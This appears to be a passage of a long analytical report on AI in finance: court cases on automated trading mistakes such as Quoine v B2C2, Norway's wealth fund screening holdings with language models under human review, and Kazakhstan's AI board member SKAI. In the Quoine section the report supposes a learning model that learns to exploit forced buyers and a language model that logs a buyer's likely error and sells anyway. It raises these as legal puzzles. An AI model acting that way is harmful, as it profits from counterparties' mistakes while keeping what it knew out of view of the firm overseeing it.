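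Liability is simpler to assign on the seller's side. Collyer Bristow describes a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. The tribunal found it remarkable that the airline would treat the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. By the same reasoning, a fund that sells itself through a chatbot would have to answer for the chatbot's promises.

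Regulators can also sue over false claims about AI, which helps customers who cannot afford to sue. FinanceFeeds' *Valdas Dapkus ordered to pay over $2.8m for FX scam Tradewale* reports one such case, in which the American derivatives regulator, the CFTC, won a default judgment over a "unique trading system" that supposedly used artificial intelligence. A court gives a default judgment when the defendant doesn't contest the case, so this one offers little evidence of how a court would handle a real trading system that performed badly.

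### Ten bitcoin for one ether

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal dealt with a system that had worked exactly as its programmer intended. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that customers had someone to trade with. Its chief technical officer estimated that Quoine did about 98% of the market-making on the exchange. B2C2, an English company, also made markets there, using software that its director, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone.

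B2C2's software calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. If there were too few orders, it could not calculate a price and would stop working. Boonen therefore gave it a fallback, or "deep price", of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. The market price at the time of the dispute was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its market-making program accordingly. The program could no longer fetch prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. The existing orders ran out over the next six days.

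On 19 April few orders remained on the exchange, and its software calculated from them that two customers who had traded with borrowed ether might be unable to repay their loans. The software automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best available price, which was B2C2's fallback price once the cheaper offers ran out. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. At the market rate, it would have received about 12 bitcoin.

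Quoine discovered the trades the next day and cancelled them, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible". In March it had posted a risk statement on its website saying it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the judges held that the statement was not part of the contract because Quoine had not alerted users to it. Quoine then had to argue that the customers' mistake meant the trades had never been binding.

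### Whose knowledge counts

Suppose a dealer means to offer a watch for $9,000 but writes $900. The buyer can usually hold the dealer to that price if he honestly thinks it is a bargain, but not if he knows it is a mistake. In Singapore, a court may also set the contract aside if the buyer didn't know of the mistake but should have, and acted unconscionably. In both situations the court has to ask what the buyer knew, but when B2C2's software sold ether for 10 bitcoin, nobody at B2C2 knew the sale was happening.

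Four of the five judges, led by Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, reasoned that the state of mind that mattered was that of the programmer, Boonen. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input, so in their view it could only do what he had programmed it to do. They asked whether he had set the fallback knowing, or in circumstances where he should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and whether he had meant to take advantage of such a mistake.

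The majority also counted anything the programmer or the person running the program learned before the trade. Someone who discovers a fault in the market and leaves the program running to profit from it is therefore in the same position as someone who planned for the fault from the start.

The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the fallback mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen had reduced it from "a very high number" to 50 bitcoin and then to 10, and had never thought in any detail about how someone might come to accept it. The judge called this opportunistic but not sinister. The majority accepted these findings, so the trades stood and Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling them. The majority also thought that the customers' mistake was really about whether the exchange would work properly, not about the price, and that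 Quoine was to blame for the exchange's failure.

The judge declined to order Quoine to return the coins to B2C2 because bitcoin's price had risen so much by the time of the trial, and left damages for a later stage.

### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He agreed that the case didn't fit the ordinary rule about mistaken terms, and relied instead on equity, the more flexible body of law that lets judges prevent unjust results. Mance, who described computers as "outworkers, not overlords", asked what a reasonable trader would have thought if they had known the circumstances of the trade. If the trader would have seen at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong, he thought a court should be able to undo the trade, as long as this did not harm innocent third parties.

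His best evidence was an email Boonen sent to Quoine at 6:15 the next morning, reporting a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority thought the email came too late to count because the contracts already existed. They added that, if anything, it helped B2C2, since a man who had designed his software to exploit a breakdown would hardly have reacted that way.

The majority's position has the advantage of certainty. Both sides chose to trade through software and did not negotiate a final check of the terms. Quoine wrote the rule that made trades irreversible, and its own mistake caused the problem. Assets can also be resold quickly after a trade. Before Quoine reversed the transactions, B2C2's software had already used nine other exchanges to sell almost a third of the bitcoin. Mance noted that nobody had argued these sales prevented the reversal, but in another case they might.

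The main argument for the dissent is that the majority's test is almost impossible to satisfy. As Mance pointed out, Boonen would have had to foresee this particular breakdown or believe that any trade at his fallback price must be an error. Under such a test, a programmer is better off not thinking too hard about why anyone would accept an absurd price. Mance also observed that the same trades could have happened without any fault by Quoine, for example if a mouse had eaten through a cable.

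On these facts Mance seems to have the better argument. The price was absurd, B2C2 recognised the breakdown as soon as it saw the trades, and Quoine acted within a day. His test would be harder to apply to a price 30% above the market during a panic, which might be an error or what a desperate buyer was willing to pay. An exchange can avoid the problem by stating in its contract the price range outside which it will cancel trades. Mance accepted that better terms could have dealt with the dispute, but replied that this is true of many situations where the law already offers relief.

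### When nobody chose the price

The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law on knowledge to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". Simmons & Simmons also thought that a court might reach a different result for a system that operates independently of its programmers.

The word "deterministic" does not reliably identify those systems. The Court of Appeal used it for software that gives the same output every time and does just what its programmer told it to do. But a trained neural network whose settings no longer change can give the same answer to the same input every time, even though nobody chose that answer. For deciding whose knowledge counts, whether a person chose the behaviour matters more than whether the software would repeat it.

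Suppose B2C2 had used a model that kept learning after its launch. The model tries higher prices when orders are scarce, earns more because forced buyers will pay any price, and eventually sets the price of one ether at 10 bitcoin. Its engineers chose its profit goal and learning method, but neither chose this price nor knew about it. Under the majority's test, the trades would probably stand, so a firm could be safer using a model it doesn't understand.

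The majority's reasoning provides some protection against this because it treats wilful blindness as knowledge. That should cover a firm that deliberately avoids looking at what its model is doing, but not a firm that looks and can't understand what it sees. A court could go further and ask whether the firm should have foreseen that a model trained only to make money would learn to exploit other people's errors. The firm's test records would then become important evidence, much as such records were going to be in *Tyndaris*.

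A large language model raises a different problem. A court can read the user's written instructions to it, but these may be no more specific than "sell at the best price you can get". Suppose the model writes in its log that the buyer has probably made an error, and then sells anyway. No person has read the log, so on a strict reading of the majority's test, nobody at the firm knew of the error. It would be odd to let the firm keep the money for that reason, since it could not keep it if an employee had written the same note. But treating text in a log as the firm's knowledge would go further than treating a program's output as the firm's act, as the Canadian tribunal did with Air Canada's chatbot and a US court did when it treated ChatGPT as the government's instrument.

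Mance's test avoids this puzzle because it doesn't depend on what the programmer or the model knew. A reasonable trader would recognise a price 250 times too high whether it came from a fixed rule, a learning model or a chatbot. But the test covers only glaring errors, and it settles only whether a trade binds the two parties to it. VWM bought its futures at an ordinary market price from sellers who had done nothing wrong, and its complaint was against its own manager, so the test would not have helped it.

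### What the parties can settle beforehand

According to Collyer Bristow, no UK court had ruled on the questions raised in *Tyndaris* as of August 2025. New legislation has not settled them either. The majority in *Quoine* thought that judges could adapt existing law but that any fundamental redesign might be a matter for legislators, and the European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. For now, much depends on what the parties agree in writing before trading starts.

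Simmons & Simmons recommend that managers prepare a document describing the type of model, its data, its testing and the level of human oversight, and use it as their main marketing material. They also expected insurers to demand minimum testing standards before covering AI systems. Such a document would have protected Tyndaris against claims about careless statements in meetings. It would also have helped VWM, because a written statement about who sets the stop-loss is much easier to prove false than a remembered conversation.

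## Norway's sovereign wealth fund: AI screening with human approval

Tyndaris and VWM could have settled much of their dispute in writing before the first trade, but a company whose shares an investor sells usually has no agreement with that investor and may never find out why it sold. Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, invests the country's oil and gas revenue and was worth about $2.3 trillion in October 2026. According to RTÉ's *Norway's wealth fund using AI to screen for ESG risks*, it owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, spread across around 7,200 companies. Since 2025 the fund has used large language models to search for signs of forced labour, corruption and fraud at companies whose shares it has just bought. Its staff then decide whether to sell.

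### From the index to a sale

The finance ministry measures the fund against a benchmark index, a list of shares with set weights. The fund buys most companies that join the index, so it does not pick most of its shares individually. Four times a year, the index provider announces which companies will join and leave. Staff check the new companies for serious problems before the fund buys them, a step called pre-screening. In 2025 they analysed 423 companies this way and rejected 17.

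Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), the part of Norway's central bank that runs the fund, uses language models to screen companies after buying their shares. According to its responsible investment report for 2025, the models scan public information about every company on its first day in the share portfolio. If a scan finds signs of a problem, the software searches further and writes a summary. Staff get the warning within 24 hours of the purchase, and NBIM states that they always review the information before making a decision.

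Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) lists five possible responses to such a risk. Staff can keep watching the company, alert colleagues, contact the company, inform the Council on Ethics (an independent body that the finance ministry appoints) or consider selling because of the financial risk. NBIM calls such a sale a risk-based divestment.

Suppose the fund buys shares in a small clothing manufacturer, and the next day an analyst receives a warning that a regional newspaper has accused the company of keeping migrant workers' passports. The analyst reads the article, checks that it concerns the right company and discusses with the portfolio manager whether to sell. If nobody reads the warning, the fund keeps the shares. On IOSCO's scale this is closer to a human in control than a human in the loop, because the software produces a warning rather than a sell order waiting for approval.

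The fund's risk monitoring team has used Anthropic's model Claude in its daily work since November 2024, a spokesperson said in TradeArabia's *$2 trillion Norway fund deploys AI to crack down on ESG breaches*. The fund also has a system that staff nicknamed "bad apples". *Harnessing AI to help run Norway's US$2 trillion sovereign wealth fund* (King, 2026) describes how it screens the whole portfolio using news, government filings, local media and data from commercial suppliers.

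The fund decided to sell or avoid 58 companies in 2025. Pre-screening led to 17 of these decisions, daily news monitoring to 18, quarterly monitoring to one, and studies of particular markets and industries to 22. NBIM does not report the language-model screen of new holdings separately, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 58 decisions it prompted.

In the first months of pre-screening in 2021, before it used language models, Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) assessed 442 companies and avoided investing in nine, or 2%. In 2025 it avoided 4% of those it assessed. The models may have contributed to the increase, but the comparison is weak evidence of this because different companies join the index each year and NBIM describes the models mainly as a check on companies it has already bought.

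### What the fund plans to hand over

At a seminar in March 2026, Stian Kirkeberg, the fund's head of machine learning and AI, said that AI agents would in time make limited decisions on their own. He told Reuters afterwards, in a report carried by the Cyprus Mail, that staff would then only monitor the agents. Fund officials said it was too early for this because the tools still make errors.

Nicolai Tangen, the chief executive, said at the time that the fund was not automating investment decisions and, as a long-term investor, had less need to than a high-frequency trader. He made an exception for trading, where the fund uses AI to analyse when to buy and sell. In his May statement to parliament's finance committee, *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, Tangen (2026) reported that the fund had cut trading costs by 30% between 2023 and 2025, saving 4.8 billion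 kroner. He called AI a significant part of the effort. Trading is a sensible place to start because its results can be judged much sooner than those of a decision to sell the clothing manufacturer.

The fund's strategy for 2026 to 2028 makes further delegation likely. European Pensions' *NBIM ‘all-in on AI’ as it publishes updated strategy* reports that NBIM wants to halve its manual processes and create "digital colleagues" for routine tasks. But when King described the "bad apples" system in June 2026, human analysts were still investigating its warnings, and the fund does not appear to have since announced that agents may sell shares.

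Kirkeberg did not specify which decisions agents would make. If an agent only chose which companies to research further, little would change for those companies. If it could sell shares while staff only monitored it, staff would be on the loop. The agent would sell the clothing manufacturer's shares by Wednesday unless somebody objected, so a false alarm that nobody read would lead to a sale.

### Why most of the warnings could be wrong

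Whether such a step would be safe depends on how often the tool is wrong. NBIM does not appear to have published error rates, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the fund screens 1,000 companies, of which 20 (2%) have a serious problem. The tool correctly flags 18 of these (90%) and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 sound companies (5%). Staff therefore receive 67 warnings, of which only 18 are right.

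This tool's warnings are false 73% of the time, even though it seems accurate. Sound companies outnumber problem companies by 49 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. At the same rates, screening 7,000 companies would produce 469 warnings, 343 of them false.

Staff therefore have to treat a warning as a reason to investigate, which takes more than reading the model's summary. In the passport case, an analyst would need to read the original article, with a translator if necessary, and check whether it concerns this manufacturer or another with a similar name. The accusation might be about a supplier, or a court might have dismissed it years ago. If ten websites repeat one newspaper's story, the analyst should count them as one source. The Council on Ethics' *The Council's activities, 2015–2025* raises a newer concern, that AI makes information easier to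 manipulate as well as to gather. A competitor could plant false stories in the small outlets that the fund's tools search.

Automation bias is a particular danger here, because a fluent summary can make a weak accusation look well researched. The fund also has little financial reason to check carefully when a holding is small, because selling a sound company would hardly affect its returns.

The fund could set the tool to flag companies only on stronger evidence. If that cut false alarms from 5% to 1% of sound companies, but also cut the share of problem companies caught from 90% to 70%, staff would get about 24 warnings, 14 of them right. They would have far less to read, but the tool would miss six problem companies instead of two.

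Human review can't correct those misses, since staff get no warning to review. The fund's other monitoring may catch some of them later. The misses are also hard to measure. In the first version of the example, only two of the 933 unflagged companies have a problem, so a thorough investigation of 100 chosen at random would probably find neither. The fund could instead test the tool on past scandals, using only articles published before each scandal became widely known. That test would be imperfect, because the model may have learned about the scandals during training.

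The published figures don't show how accurate the warnings are. In 2025, daily monitoring led staff to analyse 200 companies and sell or avoid 18. The other 182 alerts weren't necessarily wrong, because staff may have confirmed a problem but decided to talk to the company, or judged it too small to affect the share price.

### What the search can and cannot find

A tool with many false alarms can still be worth having if the fund would otherwise miss the problems. The fund has about 700 employees, fewer than one for every ten companies it invests in, and most of them have other work. They could not read the local press in every country where those companies operate.

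NBIM argues that the tools are most useful for smaller companies in emerging markets. Commercial data suppliers may have little data on these companies, and the only reports of a problem may be in small local-language outlets. In May, Tangen told the finance committee that the fund could now monitor all its companies in most of the world's languages at any time. This is an improvement because the regional newspaper's article in the clothing example might never have reached Oslo otherwise, and analysts can check an article much faster than they can find it.

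The search can still find only accusations that somebody has published. The Council on Ethics reports that information services cover more languages and companies than a decade ago, but it doubts whether the underlying information has grown or improved. In some countries, press freedom has declined and journalists and campaigners who investigate companies face greater threats. Labour abuses often go unreported where people regard them as normal, so the council has hired consultants to investigate conditions at factories and plantations.

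As a result, a company that mistreats its workers is more likely to trigger a warning in a country with a lively press, and may look clean in one where reporters fear arrest. The fund can partly correct for this by treating a lack of news from some countries as a gap in its information. Its studies of high-risk markets, which led to more sales in 2025 than any other kind of monitoring, may already do some of this.

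### Did the fund avoid losses?

NBIM claims that "in multiple instances" it sold its shares in a flagged company before the wider market reacted to the problem, and so avoided potential losses. This is plausible, since a story in a small local newspaper can take time to affect a share price, but the claim covers only the sales that turned out well.

Suppose the fund sells four flagged companies, each worth 50 million kroner. One later does 40 percentage points worse than the market, so selling it saved the fund 20 million kroner. The other three each do 15 points better, so selling them cost 22.5 million. The fund can truthfully report that it avoided a loss on the first company, even though the four sales together left it 2.5 million kroner worse off.

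To test the claim, an outsider would need a list of every sale that followed an AI warning, with the date of the warning, the sale price and the share's later performance against the market over a period chosen in advance, and would have to subtract trading costs from the result. They would also need to know what happened to flagged companies that the fund kept, and whether its older methods would have found the same problems, and when. The fund now screens every new company with language models, so it has no unscreened group for comparison. It could still run its older methods separately for a year and record which problems each approach found first.

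NBIM publishes none of this for the AI tool, but it measures the effect of all its risk-based divestments. Since 2012, these divestments have added 0.68 percentage points to the fund's cumulative return on shares, worth 12 billion kroner. In 2025, the first year in which language models screened every new holding, the divestments reduced the return on shares by 0.04 percentage points. If shares made up 70% of the fund, the proportion the ministry prescribes, the reduction cost the fund roughly 6 billion kroner.

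The 2025 result is weak evidence against the tool because it reflects hundreds of companies the fund sold in earlier years, and one year is a short period for judging investments. Most of the long-term gain came before the tool existed, so that gain is not evidence for the tool.

The fund made the decisions in the report's two detailed success stories before it began screening every new holding with language models, so neither shows whether that screening works. In 2024 it avoided a small producer of agricultural commodities after finding signs of fraud, which earned it 52 million kroner relative to the market in 2025. In 2018 it sold a steel producer with a poor safety record, and the sale had earned it 115 million kroner by 2025. For the first few years after the sale, the steel producer's shares kept up with the market and then slightly outperformed it, so the decision would have looked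 like a mistake if the fund had measured it earlier.

### Who answers for a sale

The staff who handled the warning are the people best placed to judge a particular sale. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026) sets out the long chain of accountability above them. Parliament, the Storting, endorses the framework for responsible investment and the decisions that matter most for the fund's risk and return. The finance ministry sets the strategy and gives the central bank, Norges Bank, a mandate. The bank's Executive Board has delegated the daily running of the fund to Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), as NBIM's *Responsible investment 2025* explains.

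The ministry deliberately stays out of individual investments. If ministers could choose which companies to sell, they might use the fund for foreign policy, and other governments would treat each sale as a political act. The drawback is that ministers can't be expected to know whether an analyst checked the article about the clothing manufacturer.

NBIM's risk monitoring team and portfolio managers see individual cases. Its leaders and the Executive Board get regular updates on responsible investment, but NBIM doesn't specify whether these cover every AI-assisted sale. The ministry mostly examines overall results. Two academics it asked to review the fund's management estimated that the bank's departures from the index had added more than 400 billion kroner after costs between 1998 and 2024. A few mistaken sales of small companies would not noticeably change that total.

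Parliament also receives aggregate figures. Tangen told the finance committee about the savings from AI and the number of languages it covers, but gave no figures for warnings, mistakes or AI-assisted sales.

The Supervisory Council is the oversight body best able to examine details. Its job, as described in Stortinget's *Innstilling fra finanskomiteen om Norges Banks representantskap*, is to supervise the bank, approve its accounts, choose its auditor and report to parliament at least once a year. The council also asks about particular investments. Norges Bank's *Oppfølging av SPUs investeringer i Israel* (2025), a reply from the Executive Board, recounts that the council questioned the bank about its holdings in Israel in September 2025 and, after receiving an answer, decided to write again. The minutes of Norges Bank's Supervisory Council (2026) show that in February 2026 members asked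 the bank's governor how the board was improving its knowledge of information technology, including AI.

The Supervisory Council could therefore ask about an AI-assisted sale, but it would first need a reason to single out that sale. An auditor can confirm from the accounts how many shares the fund sold and at what price, but not whether the accusation behind the sale was true. To address this, the council could check a random sample of warnings in confidence every year and publish only the error rate. Parliament would learn how well the tool works, and the fund would not have to name any company.

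The public can see even less. According to Norges Bank Investment Management's *What is a risk-based divestment?*, the fund publishes its criteria and the kinds of risk involved, but not the names of the companies it sells. Readers can check the fund's list of holdings for missing companies, but a company's absence doesn't show why the fund sold it. The fund updates the list only twice a year, so a company it buys in March and sells two days later may never appear.

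### Sold for financial risk or excluded on ethical grounds

Until November 2025 the fund could also exclude a company for ethical reasons, such as serious human rights violations or making certain weapons. The Council on Ethics investigated and made a recommendation, and the Executive Board decided. A forced-labour case could lead to either a risk-based sale or an ethical exclusion, but the ethical procedure gave the company far better protection.

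| | Risk-based sale | Ethical exclusion, under the rules until November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The fund's published procedure does not require any. | The council had to tell the company which issues could lead to exclusion. |
| Chance to respond | Only if the fund chooses to discuss the problem with the company. | The company could give its views early on and, in cases about its conduct, comment on a draft. |
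| Published reasons | Criteria and totals, without company names. | The council's recommendation and the bank's decision. |
| Route back | The fund may reverse its decision if the company improves. | The council reviewed exclusions every year and could recommend ending them. |

NBIM calls risk-based divestment a last resort and says it tries dialogue and voting first. But it may also sell if the investment is relatively small and dialogue is unlikely to work. Both conditions could easily apply to a small emerging-market company that the fund bought into the day before, the kind of company for which NBIM finds its AI tools most useful.

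Companies can return to the fund after a risk-based divestment or an exclusion. Since 2012 the fund has reversed 39 of its 633 risk-based divestment decisions, 14 of them in 2025. Between 2015 and 2025 it excluded 88 companies on the council's recommendation and revoked 20 exclusions, though some of those 20 exclusions may date from before 2015. The larger difference is that an excluded company knows what it has to fix. A company whose shares the fund sold quietly may not know it was accused, so it can't point out that the news report was about another company.

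There is a good argument for treating ethical exclusions differently from quiet sales. An ethical exclusion is a public accusation by a state body, which can damage a company's reputation and influence other investors. A quiet sale has neither effect, and no company has a right to keep a particular shareholder. If the fund announced its concerns before selling, the share price could also fall before it sold its shares. The ministry therefore allows some secrecy to protect the fund's financial interests.

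That argument justifies secrecy before a sale better than it justifies permanent secrecy. Once the fund has sold its shares, it could privately tell the company what the accusation was and invite a correction. This would take some staff time and might lead to arguments, but it would give the fund an easy way to find its tool's mistakes. Publishing the reasons would be harder to defend, because the fund would be spreading accusations it had checked only well enough to justify a sale.

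### The ethical rules in late 2026

The ethical procedure is now suspended. In the summer of 2025 the fund sold its shares in the American manufacturer Caterpillar and several Israeli companies because of the risk that they were contributing to human rights violations, and the United States protested. On 4 November parliament asked for a review of the ethical rules. Three days later the government appointed a commission and introduced interim rules, described in the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025). The government has denied trying to avoid upsetting the United States, according to MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*.

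Under the interim rules, the Council on Ethics still investigates companies, but it can no longer recommend exclusion. It sends its risk assessments to the bank and does not publish them. The bank can then talk to the company, vote at its shareholder meetings or sell its shares under the ordinary investment mandate. MyJoyOnline reported in October 2026 that the fund had made no ethics-based divestments since the suspension. A human rights concern can still lead to a sale, but the company then has no right to notice or published reasons.

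AI may have a growing role in these cases too. European Pensions' *Norges Bank strengthens coordination with Council on Ethics amid Israeli scrutiny* reported that the bank promised in August 2025 to share its new AI monitoring tools with the council. A false story picked up by the fund's tool could then mislead both bodies, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

The commission delivered its proposals on 15 October 2026. It wants to permanently end the council's right to recommend exclusions, though the council would still analyse the risk of serious violations. The council's chair has said he will resign if the government adopts this, according to ABC Color's *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza* (2026). He argues that the old model made exclusions consistent and open, and kept politics out of them. The commission, however, warns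 that other countries increasingly see ethical exclusions as political statements and might retaliate against Norway, as Realtid's *Norska oljefonden kan få investera i kärnvapen efter förslag om regeländring* reports.

Both concerns are reasonable, but secrecy is a poor answer to the second. Foreign governments can still notice when the fund sells a large holding, and without published reasons they can guess at the motive. The proposals now go to public consultation. Realtid expects parliament to vote in mid-2027, and the interim rules apply until then.

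## Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund: an AI system with a board vote

Kazakhstan's fund, Samruk-Kazyna, has an AI system on its board of directors with a vote equal to the prime minister's, whereas Norway's fund uses AI to warn staff about companies and lets the staff decide what to do. Kazakhstan's government owns all of Samruk-Kazyna's shares. The fund controls most of the country's national companies and had $96 billion in assets in December 2026, according to *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026). Under *On Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Republic of Kazakhstan, 2012), the board approves the fund's budget, sets the terms of its bonds and decides whether to buy or sell stakes of 10% or more in other companies.

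### What SKAI is and who runs it

The system is called SKAI, short for Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence. Marabai reports in *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine* that it uses Alem LLM, a Kazakh-language model that Kazakhstan developed with Kai-Fu Lee's company 01.ai. According to Samruk-Kazyna's announcement, *First in the Region* (2025), SKAI analyses regulations, internal documents and the board's decisions since 2008. It runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies.

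The government's account of SKAI's first board meeting, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025), adds that the fund uploaded all board documents since 2008 and that SKAI "was trained accordingly". This could mean that engineers used the documents to adjust the model itself, or only that the model searches them when asked a question. The difference matters to anyone investigating a vote, because engineers can usually list the documents a model retrieved in a search, but if they adjusted the model itself, it may be impossible to trace an answer to a particular page.

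The fund introduced SKAI as an "independent" board member. Independent directors are supposed to have no ties that could bias them towards the owner or the managers. But a government ministry owns the language model, the prime minister chairs the board, and Kazakhtelecom, a company in the fund's group, runs the computer. A person with similar ties to the ministry and Kazakhtelecom would not count as independent. The fund now seems less sure of the label, since a later list in Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* names four independent directors, all human, and describes SKAI only as a member.

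### Six meetings and no published dissent

On 25 September 2025 the government removed a presidential aide from the board, leaving six members, according to the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange notice *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025). The government elected SKAI to the board the next day.

At its first meeting, in October, SKAI reported that the fund had bought 721 billion tenge of goods from domestic producers in nine months, 75% more than a year earlier. It counted 7,227 contracts with 497 producers, against 414 contracts with 516 producers in the same months of 2024. The 2024 contract count seems too low for 516 producers and is probably missing a digit, either in the data or in the government's summary. The summary doesn't mention anyone asking about it. Reporting procurement figures is also a job for the fund's staff rather than for a director.

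Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, a chapter of the fund's annual report for 2025, records that SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held after its election. According to a note, directors who missed meetings did so "for objective reasons", with no separate reason given for SKAI.

Sixteen of the board's 21 meetings that year were absentee meetings, in which directors send in ballots instead of gathering to discuss the agenda. The report doesn't give the number of absentee meetings among SKAI's seven, but the board met in person only five times, so at least two were absentee, and SKAI must have voted in at least one of those.

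The only public account of how SKAI voted comes from a government briefing in January 2026, described in BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026). The fund's head of digitalisation said that each meeting had three to seven items, and that SKAI gave an opinion on each and then voted based on that opinion. Over six meetings, that makes 18 to 42 votes. He said SKAI had voted in favour on practically every item, as had the other directors.

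The word "practically" allows for a few exceptions, but the fund doesn't appear to have published any of SKAI's individual votes, dissents or opinions. It should have the records, because company law requires the minutes of in-person meetings to show how each director voted on each item.

Boards tend to settle disagreements before a vote, so near-unanimity is normal and not a sign that SKAI is faulty. But it also means there is no evidence yet that SKAI has improved a decision. The past decisions SKAI draws on may also bias it toward approval. Most proposals that reach a board are ones management expects to pass, so a model that searches 17 years of decisions for precedents will mostly find approvals. Those decisions also come from a fund that, in President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev's words as Kemelova reports them, had become associated with excessive bureaucracy, economic inefficiency and corruption.

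The fund could test for this on past cases, as Norway's fund could with its screening tool. It could give SKAI the original papers for 20 old projects that failed and 20 that succeeded. If SKAI approved all 40, its vote would be worthless as a check.

### When the eighth vote matters

The board decides by simple majority. In May 2026 it had seven human members and SKAI, so a proposal needed five of eight votes if everyone voted. Without SKAI, it would have needed four of seven.

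| Human votes, for and against | Result without SKAI | If SKAI votes for | If SKAI votes against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–2 or a wider majority for | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 4–3 | Passes | Passes, 5–3 | Tie, 4–4 |
| 3–4 | Fails | Tie, 4–4 | Fails, 3–5 |
| 2–5 or a wider majority against | Fails | Fails | Fails |

SKAI's vote therefore matters only if the human directors split four to three. This would happen in 55% of votes if each director voted at random, but it will hardly ever happen on a board that agrees on nearly everything.

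A tied proposal fails unless the company's charter gives the chair a casting vote, which Kazakh law allows. With a casting vote, the prime minister, two other directors and SKAI could defeat the other four humans. That would shift power significantly, because the prime minister heads the government whose ministry owns the model.

In 2025 SKAI never voted alongside more than six humans, because the seventh, who joined in December, missed all three of his meetings. If six humans split three to three, SKAI's vote would decide the outcome.

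SKAI may have more influence through its opinions than through its vote. If directors read its opinion before making up their minds, a persuasive paragraph could sway three or four of them, especially given automation bias. The board could guard against this by having the human directors write down their provisional views before reading SKAI's opinion.

Whoever writes SKAI's instructions also has some of this influence. A model asked whether buying a power station fits the fund's plan may well answer yes. The same model might answer no if it were told to find the three most likely ways the purchase could lose money and to vote against it if any of them was serious. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana News that people would write these prompts and that outsiders would never learn how they had framed them. The fund could answer this criticism by publishing SKAI's standing instructions,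 since these need not contain confidential details of any particular deal.

### Can a program be a director?

Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only individuals to serve on a board of directors. When QAMS, an association of minority shareholders, questioned the appointment, the fund relied on the separate law that governs it, under which its sole shareholder elects the board.

Yersain Ospanov, a lawyer at the Kazakh firm Unicase, examines this argument in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025) and points out that the provision settles who elects the directors but not who is eligible. General company law applies to the fund unless the fund's own law provides otherwise, and the fund's law contains no eligibility rule. If the power to elect were enough, the government could presumably also appoint a company as a director, which ordinary Kazakh company law doesn't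 allow.

The financial regulator rejected the fund's position more bluntly. In a reply that QAMS published and ТАСС reported in *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*, it said that the rule is mandatory for every joint-stock company, whether or not the state owns it, and that an independent director needs professional judgement and bears personal and fiduciary responsibility. The fund's sustainability report also undercuts its case by stating that the criteria for selecting directors follow the law on joint-stock companies.

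The best defence of the appointment is the practical point that the rule mainly protects shareholders, and the only shareholder chose SKAI. But the fund also borrows from bondholders and forms joint ventures with private investors, and both have an interest in directors who can be held to account.

The regulator's reply did not remove SKAI from the board. After a human director left in March 2026, KASE's *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2026) counted seven remaining members, including SKAI. *ەربولات دوسايەۆ «سامۇرىق-قازىنا» ديرەكتورلار كەڭەسىنەن شىعارىلدى* (2026), from the state news agency Kazinform, counted six and named only the humans. After another human joined in April, KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) reported that the board "consists of eight people". QAMS also asked the Prosecutor General for a legal assessment,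 but no ruling appears to have followed.

Kazakhstan's AI law, which took effect on 18 January 2026 according to PwC's *Президент подписал Закон «Об искусственном интеллекте»* (2025), does not settle the dispute. The law, *On Artificial Intelligence* (Republic of Kazakhstan, 2025), defines an AI system as "an object of information technology" and doesn't mention directors. Kazakhstan Today's *Tokayev signs law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the president's office described such systems as tools that humans use, which is hard to reconcile with a seat on a board. Parliament amended other statutes at the same time, but Ospanov in December and the regulator in its January reply both treated the rule that directors must be human as still in force.

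### Ballots, quorum and delegation

Kazakh company law forbids directors to transfer their functions to anyone else. SKAI can't sign an absentee ballot, so an employee presumably has to fill it in or submit it. Ospanov warns that a court could interpret this as delegation.

The answer probably depends on whether the employee can change the vote. An employee who can is arguably the real director, although nobody elected them. If the employee only passes on SKAI's answer, the program decides and nobody takes responsibility for its choice. The AI law similarly distinguishes systems whose decisions a person can correct or cancel from highly autonomous ones whose decisions nobody can. It leaves the rules for highly autonomous systems to other laws.

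SKAI could also affect the quorum, the minimum number of directors who must take part. By law this is at least half the board, so a board of eight needs four. If three humans and SKAI vote, there is a quorum only if SKAI counts as a director. If it doesn't, only three of seven directors have taken part, and the decision would be invalid.

This did not happen in 2025. The attendance table shows that five of the human directors took part in all 21 meetings, so the board never needed SKAI for a quorum, unless the charter sets an unusually high one. The directors also agreed on nearly everything, so removing SKAI's votes would almost certainly not have changed any result.

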